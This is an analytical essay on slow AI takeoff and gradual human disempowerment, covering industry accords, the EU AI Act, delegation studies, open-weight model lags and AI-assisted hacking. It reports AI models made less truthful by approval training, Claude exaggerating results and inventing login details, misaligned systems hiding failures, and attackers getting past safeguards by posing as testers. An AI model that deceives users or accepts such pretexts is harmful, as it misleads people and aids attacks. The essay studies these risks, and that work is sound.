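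On 29 September, President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

An accord between rivals could in principle solve the problem of acting alone, because every company would accept the same burdens. But if nobody can enforce it, a company has little reason to believe the others will keep to it when the burdens grow. None of the three Chinese developers in the leading group signed the accord. It also concerns how companies check themselves, so a company could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as before.

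In the European Union, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The duties include human oversight and cover uses such as hiring and education, so the delay is more relevant to gradual disempowerment than to sudden takeover. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it will grow sixteenfold between the amendment and December 2027. The amendment also tightened the Act by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The new dates alone don't show whether legislators were responding to foreign competition.

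Laws can make company policies harder to weaken quietly, because critics will notice if a company loosens rules it has to publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements in California and the EU. But requiring companies to publish their rules doesn't by itself determine how strict those rules are.

### Slowness by necessity and by agreement

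AI progress could be slow because developers run short of chips or get stuck on a hard research problem, or because they agree to slow down. The difference matters for both the time-to-fix claim and the erosion claim.

A technical limit slows every developer that faces it, whether or not they trust each other. But nobody can prolong it when safety researchers need more time, and a breakthrough could end it without warning. Developers also still compete under the limit. If a chip shortage allows each company one large training run a year, a company that spends three months on safety checks can still lose customers to one that doesn't.

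An agreement can make the next step in AI development depend on whether the last system was safe, which can give people time when they need it. It can also keep careful companies from falling behind. But an agreement can break down, and a party that secretly breaks it may gain a lead.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, argues for what he calls capability restraint because alignment research takes time even if AI does most of it. If developers can't make the next generation safe before they build it, they must either slow down or accept catastrophe. He therefore wants people to develop the ability to slow down even if they don't yet know whether they will need it.

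Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a company or country to hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", using up its advantage to work on safety, or it can drop out of the race and fall behind. Anthropic's commitment to wait while it has a significant lead is an example of the first. In a close race there is hardly any lead to burn, and if one developer drops out, the rest can still cause a catastrophe. This is why he thinks collective restraint is so important.

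### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be more like a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

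Some made-up values show how this works. Let a future led by your country be worth 1, one led by your rival 0.5, a shared one 0.75 and extinction 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. Your expected result is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to rush if its rival rushes. If it isn't sure what its rival will do, holding back is better as long as it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Verifying what the rival is doing could therefore change the country's decision even if its values stayed the same. If a future led by its rival were worth less than about 0.11 to it, the country would rush either way, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma or something worse.

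This makes Anthropic's reasoning in February look risky. In a stag hunt, a company that expects its rivals to race and plans accordingly gives them more reason to race. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors gives them less reason to race, because they can expect that being careful won't leave them at a disadvantage. Carlsmith notes that some players may not believe in the danger. They would race whatever anyone else did and wouldn't want an agreement.

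Restraint also prolongs other risks. Around 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith uses 0.1% as a rough yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks each year of delay would easily achieve this for at least a few years. But if every extra year of competition also carried a 1% risk of permanent disempowerment, as in an earlier example, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk from misalignment by about one more percentage point.

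He is fairly pessimistic about regulation within a country, but less so than about international agreements, because governments exist partly to solve coordination problems. International agreements could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, give up ground to authoritarian states, or fail after chips had piled up for years.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement in much more detail. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join later. Every country regulates its own companies, so there is no global regulator. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a long pause at the level of top human experts. If researchers still haven't solved alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely.

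The plan has four principles:

- **Buy time.** AI improves every year, but no country allows AI research to accelerate out of control.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the best systems.
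- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, countries destroy the data centres built since it began.

Verification would rely on the fact that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The hardware for checking them would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The team thinks a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

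The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. He expects alignment to take much longer than a few months because developers may need to stop several times and even restart some training with a different design, and because misaligned systems might hide their failures.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent a faster race if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo expects the world to have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power by then as it had at the start. Returning to the original amount would mean destroying 90% or 99% of it. With so few Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, most of the economy would presumably depend on the data centres that house this computing power. Governments might hesitate to destroy them, and a country that expected this would have less reason to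 keep to the deal.

### Would an agreement remove the pressure?

An agreement like Plan A would relieve much of the pressure on developers to skip safety work. A company could investigate a failure for six months without falling behind its competitors, and its published research would help others fix the same problem. This would considerably strengthen the claim that a slow takeoff gives developers time to fix problems. The agreement would also reduce the danger of a few companies or politicians controlling everyone else, since many companies in different countries would sell similar AI.

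But the gradual loss of control also depends on competition between the people and organisations that use AI. The imaginary panel company from earlier would still have rivals that sent quotes in three minutes, and the company and its rivals would all have access to AI at the level of top human experts. Plan A would spread such systems widely, which might even increase the pressure to stop checking their decisions. Workers would receive a citizens' dividend, but they would then depend on the government for their income, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

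Countries could extend the agreement to cover delegation to AI, for example by requiring a person to approve large contracts or decisions about welfare. The panel company could then keep its managers without losing customers, as long as its competitors had to do the same. Such a rule would be much harder to verify than a limit on computing power, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but can't easily tell whether a manager read a contract before signing it.

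## Field studies and experiments on delegating work to AI

Much of the best field evidence on delegating work to AI comes from software, because programmers were among the first to hand much of their work to AI. Software companies also keep records of who reviewed each change to their code, whereas inspectors would struggle to tell whether a manager had read a contract.

A study of delegation may find that people hand more work to AI, check its output less, lose the skill to do the work themselves, or lose influence over the result. One of these changes doesn't have to lead to the next. A restaurant owner who hires a bookkeeper may forget how to do her own accounts, but she can still replace the bookkeeper.

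### Code review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone other than the author normally reviews. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

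| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

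The fall in the share of pull requests reviewed by a human, from 89% to 68%, understates the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there are now about 310, and the number with no human review has risen from 11 to 99. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more careful work than before but still falling behind the growing volume.

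So people at this company delegated more and checked a smaller share of the results, but there is little sign so far that the code got worse. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He et al. warn that these measures miss many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain later. Reviewers also don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to be added to the program after the first review.

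Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after about nine months, though He and colleagues put the gain closer to 1.5 times under stricter controls. Managers therefore had most of a year to notice how code review was changing. But the company measured progress by the number of finished pull requests, which would have been the same no matter who reviewed them.

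This evidence comes from one company, which was unusual in putting no limit on what developers could spend on AI. Its leaders also chose to move much of the reviewing to AI, and near the end of the period they let AI approve some changes by itself. Even where engineers stopped reading changes, the leaders still decided how the company worked.

The evidence from open-source software is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the study. People reviewed about 80% of the other pull requests throughout the study. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the contributors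 with the most signs of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI doesn't explain the whole difference.

A few companies have deliberately given up human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." But the developers in the same study reported that AI review improved quality and speed, and some used it to decide which changes most needed their attention. Using AI this way can strengthen human oversight by letting people spend their limited time on the changes most likely to do harm.

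### How much people hand over

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* uses millions of interactions to study how much freedom people give its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for permission before each action. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for permission about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Some of the increase may be because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

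Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Watching an agent and stopping it when it goes wrong may be better supervision than routinely clicking "approve". The study is good evidence that people delegate more as they gain experience, but it doesn't establish that they supervise less well. Anthropic also concluded that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, according to the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

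Anthropic reports much more delegation among its own staff. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work. The share of code is a poor measure of influence, because an engineer can specify exactly what a program should do and have Claude write it. The share of research led is a better measure, though people still supervised that work.

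Other figures suggest that delegation is still limited. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau data that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed in August. At that pace, the share would take almost five more years to reach half. Adoption rarely grows at a constant rate, but a firm counts as a user long before it lets AI make important decisions.

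Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. The cause is disputed because interest rates rose and the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom ended around the time generative AI appeared, and both affected many of the same jobs. If AI is partly responsible, employers have delegated to it some of the work that beginners used to do. The effect on oversight could take a decade to appear, because a company that stops hiring junior programmers keeps its experienced reviewers for now but isn't training anyone to replace them.

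### Delegating personal decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone who cares about a local forest but is short of time asks AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect their position, they have been disempowered in this sense, even though they could have written one themselves.

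A conversation rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured its potential to disempower them. They used Claude to rate that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

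Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because they include only people who revealed the problem in the same conversation.

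To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 other interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Conversations about sensitive subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, people had become more willing to confide in them, or different people were leaving ratings. Better models could produce such a rise just by drawing fewer complaints about mistakes. If 50 out of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, the rate is 5%. If better models then eliminate 300 ratings that were complaints about mistakes, the same 50 make up about 7% of the remaining 700.

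Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average conversation. They rated conversations lower than average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, but higher when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This fits the worry that people may choose flattering assistants over truthful ones. Training models on such ratings might reward the wrong behaviour, although the Anthropic training model that the researchers tested neither encouraged nor discouraged it much.

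The study is evidence that some people delegate personal judgments to AI and that a few lose influence over parts of their own lives. It doesn't measure anyone's influence over companies or governments. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers suggest how the two kinds of disempowerment might be linked. If teams of people and AI produce work that no longer reflects the people's values, but outcompete people who work alone, more of the economy could come to run on such work, though nobody has tested that step.

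Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from deference and loss of skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation. On this view, losing a skill is disempowering only if people needed it to understand their situation or to act on their values.

### Training models to win approval

The case against slow, multipolar takeoff depends partly on competition making AI systems worse for people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two versions of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict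 what the audience thought of each version.

GPT-4o then checked how many of the texts were misleading or otherwise harmful. These are the rates before training and after the second method:

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
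| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material. In a separate check, people compared 925 pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama's 56% of the time, so its advantage wasn't limited to simulated customers.

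The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it is. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but only to about one post in twenty. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

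The simulated audience saw only the texts, so it couldn't check claims against the product. Real customers can return a watch case falsely advertised as silicone, and a shop that keeps disappointing them may lose business. More fundamentally, the competitors were two drafts by the same model, so a monopolist that wanted more clicks could train its model the same way. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training AI to win approval can make it less truthful, but it doesn't show that having more companies makes the problem worse. It also didn't measure whether people delegated more or checked less, though it is still relevant to delegation because weak checking is more dangerous if market pressure makes the AI less honest.

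### Working without the AI

People can take work back from AI only if some of them know how to do it. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, described in the review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster at the task. Screen recordings suggested that engineers who used the AI to help them understand the work learned more than those who handed the work over to it. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

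The same review covers trials with 1,222 participants in total. AI help improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later performance without AI by about 0.4 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, found the opposite. Students who could use AI while learning did better on a later test without it. They learned about a quarter more in a session than students without AI, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the test rules reduces the estimated benefit, in one version from about 0.27 standard deviations to 0.15, but doesn't eliminate it. Participants who asked the AI to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no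 longer had access. In both trials, the way people used AI seems to be an important part of the explanation.

Outside formal trials, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and competition website where nobody enforces a ban on AI. Users whose activity showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who belonged to teams for two elite contests that forbid AI. These contests may select people who already use AI to practise more effectively, or the prospect of a test without AI may encourage them to use it that way. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

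People may also overestimate how well they could manage without AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute once it was no longer available, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, but those who asked also scored higher with help than they later did alone, so an employer who saw only their assisted scores would overestimate their skills.

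Most of this research is about failing to gain a skill rather than losing one. Shen and Tamkin's engineers learned less about one library, but they didn't forget how to program, and they could presumably have learned the library later. The trials are also too short to show what happens to a surgeon or a tax inspector who stops practising for ten years.

### Following bad advice

Keeping people in charge of decisions protects them only if they notice when AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations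 for three of the cases.

Doctors given sound AI recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

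The trial shows that checking was weak, even among doctors trained to do it. It doesn't show that AI made them worse at diagnosis, because every doctor had access to it. The sample was small, and the cases were fictitious.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore helped a good deal, which is one reason to worry about a profession that trains fewer beginners. However, the researchers made up the suggestions, so the error rate was not that of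 a real product.

Following AI advice can still be sensible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without AI. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. On average, they do better with AI if it is right more than 60% of the time. Patients would benefit from an AI that was right 95% of the time, even if doctors rarely caught its mistakes.

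But the doctors would then provide little protection against systematic errors. If an AI system consistently favoured a certain drug, or had an aim that nobody intended, the doctors who were supposed to notice might approve most of its recommendations. They would still have the authority to refuse, but less influence over treatment than their job titles suggest.

### How to recognise a permanent loss

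These studies are evidence about the early stages of gradual disempowerment. People are delegating more, and in some cases they check less or learn less. Nobody in these studies tried to take work back from AI and failed. The software company could still go back to commenting on 39% of pull requests, but its reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many as they do now, or its developers would have to produce fewer. That would be expensive and might help a competitor, but expense alone doesn't make the change irreversible.

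To show an irreversible loss, researchers would have to follow organisations for years and find that returning to work without AI keeps getting harder. They would also need cases in which organisations wanted to go back and couldn't, because skilled staff had left, customers had gone elsewhere, or other organisations' systems no longer worked with theirs. A single company that can't function without AI is still subject to courts and legislators, so a whole society would lose control only if this happened in many institutions at once, including those that normally correct the others.

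There is even less evidence on whether slow takeoff makes such a loss more likely. None of these studies compares gradual adoption with rapid adoption, or a competitive market with a monopoly. In the coding data, people seem to delegate more the longer they use AI. But the models improved during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice.

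Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI. This would help, but the override rate can fall because the AI has improved. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of an AI system's mistakes and never rejects good work. If the system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer overrides it 80 times. If a better version makes 20 mistakes, an equally careful reviewer overrides it 16 times. A reviewer who had stopped paying attention and rejected 16 of the 1,000 decisions at random would have the same override rate.

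A company could tell these two reviewers apart by planting known errors, as the medical researchers did. It could slip a few faulty changes into its review queue each month, remove them before release, and record how many its reviewers caught. If reviewers caught 80% one year and 40% the next, their checking would have weakened, however good the AI was. If better tools or lighter workloads brought the figure back up, the decline would have been reversible. Researchers have started to test such remedies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 doctors, which tests a prompt meant to make them scrutinise AI recommendations more closely when the AI is likely to be wrong.

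Skill and influence need their own tests. A hospital that rehearses working without AI could record whether its error rate and waiting times on those days get worse from year to year. To measure influence, a government could record how often citizens who objected to an automated decision got it changed, how long that took, and whether the agency ever changed the system as a result. It could also track what happened when an agency or company tried to return a task to people. There would be little reason to worry if such attempts became rarer because people were satisfied, but if they remained common and succeeded less often over time, that would be much stronger evidence of disempowerment than any study so far.

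## Data on the spread of capable models and their misuse

A slow takeoff might also weaken human control by giving more people access to dangerous capabilities. If one developer completed the takeoff in eight months and everyone else was six months behind, few people outside that company would have comparable models before it ended. If the takeoff lasted ten years with the same lag, almost every skill the leader's models gained would reach other companies, criminals and hobbyists before it ended. The harm would depend on how they used the models and how well everyone else had prepared.

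### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw it afterwards or see how people use it, so once an open-weight model has a dangerous skill, that skill is widely available.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the record-holder was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as caught up with an older record-holder if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

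This standard is generous, and the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to have the higher score. The gap between the scores averaged 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

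The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag for hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for beginners and others for experts with ten years of experience. In the second, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. To measure an open-weight model's lag, AISI looked for the earlier closed model that had done about equally well and counted the months between the two releases.

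It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two later estimates, including one from an index built only from hacking tests.

| Skill | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard | Epoch AI |
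| Short hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (V4-Pro) | AISI |
| Simulated attack on a network | Almost 7 months (GLM-5.2), more than 7 (V4-Pro) | AISI |
| Hacking index, October 2026 | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

None of these figures applies to every skill. The lag differs even between two kinds of hacking test, and AISI warns against applying its results to anything other than hacking. Past lags also don't show how long open-weight models will need to match a sudden improvement. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the two open-weight models it tested had only caught up with systems from before those jumps. For biology, a lag on written tests would be a poor guide to when people could do the laboratory work.

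### From a few partners to anyone with a computer

AI hacking skills have spread in four overlapping stages. In the first, only the developer and its chosen partners have access. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because the model could find and exploit critical software flaws by itself. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders. At this stage, employees, partners and anyone who steals the model could misuse it. The developer's own agents can also do damage, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

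Defenders can look for flaws before most attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, fixed 271 flaws found by the newer Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Once the developer releases the model with safeguards, anyone with an account can try to misuse it. But the developer can still refuse requests, monitor use, ban accounts and strengthen the safeguards when someone gets around them. Companies that had no early access can start using the model to check their own software.

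Competitors then imitate the model, for example through distillation, where they train their own models on the stronger model's answers. Someone who has lost access to one company's model can move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and defenders have to rely on that competitor to stop them.

This stage can be short. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July, 11 days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing bodies, found the model well below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

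In the last stage, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. This may also be cheap, as AISI estimates that one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Defenders can no longer control access, so they have to protect the targets. They can also run the model privately, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

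### The adaptation period

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a skill first appears in frontier AI models and when it becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because any level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach over time and trying to contain it forever would require very intrusive controls.

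In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a hospital's computers, these might be a ban on selling the attack software, prompt security updates and offline copies of patients' records. They also apply this framework to losing control to AI decision-makers, so it covers gradual disempowerment as well as misuse.

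An adaptation period is long enough only if defences are ready before it ends. If the period lasts six months and a defence takes two years to prepare, people are exposed for 18 months.

Slower AI progress lengthens the adaptation period only if the followers slow down too. If everyone improved at 7 points a year instead of 14, the followers would need about 14 months instead of seven to close the 8-point gap with the leader. But if only the leader slowed down, the followers would be closer behind when it reached the next dangerous skill, and defenders would have less time. A pause by one careful company could therefore shorten the adaptation period, while an agreement that also covered its competitors could lengthen it.

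Defenders may also have to prepare for several dangers at once. An essay on the blog Hyperdimensional predicts that AI models will soon gain other skills that, like finding software flaws, have both good and bad uses. Each would bring its own urgent effort to get ahead of attackers, and the essay predicts that these efforts will overlap. A slower takeoff would spread the efforts out.

### Evidence of misuse

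The best-documented attack using a safeguarded model is an espionage campaign by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's November 2025 case report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got past the safeguards by telling Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

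A case report can establish that a kind of misuse is possible, but this one has no comparison group to show how much the attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic wrote the report about its own product, and outsiders could check little of it. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or invented login details, so the attackers still had to check its work. A state espionage group already has skilled hackers, so the case is better evidence that AI saves experts labour than that it turns beginners into attackers.

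Anthropic noticed GTG-1002's campaign, banned its accounts and warned the victims. It could have done none of this if the group had been running an open-weight model on its own computers.

A later report comes closer to showing wider misuse, though few details are known. Mother Jones, citing *The Information*, reports that hackers used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. They apparently got around some safeguards by telling the models that they were in a harmless test environment. Because the hackers used several companies' models, no single company could cut them off completely.

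*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

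Because so few people succeeded, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. A trial of this size would more often than not fail to detect a doubling of a 6.6% success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

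The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make difficult laboratory work easy for beginners. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and it did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who would have less trouble with the practical work.

### The flaws disclosed in October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the PHP Foundation announced two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a web server. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two security groups had found them independently with the help of AI. Experts had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work.

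The discovery is strong evidence that defenders use the same capability that people fear in attackers. Two groups found the flaws separately, which suggests that attackers could have found them too, and somebody may have done so. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded the first attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and doesn't know how the attacker got the details.

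After finding a flaw, defenders still had to fix it. The PHP team had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent and kept changing its mind about the solution, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

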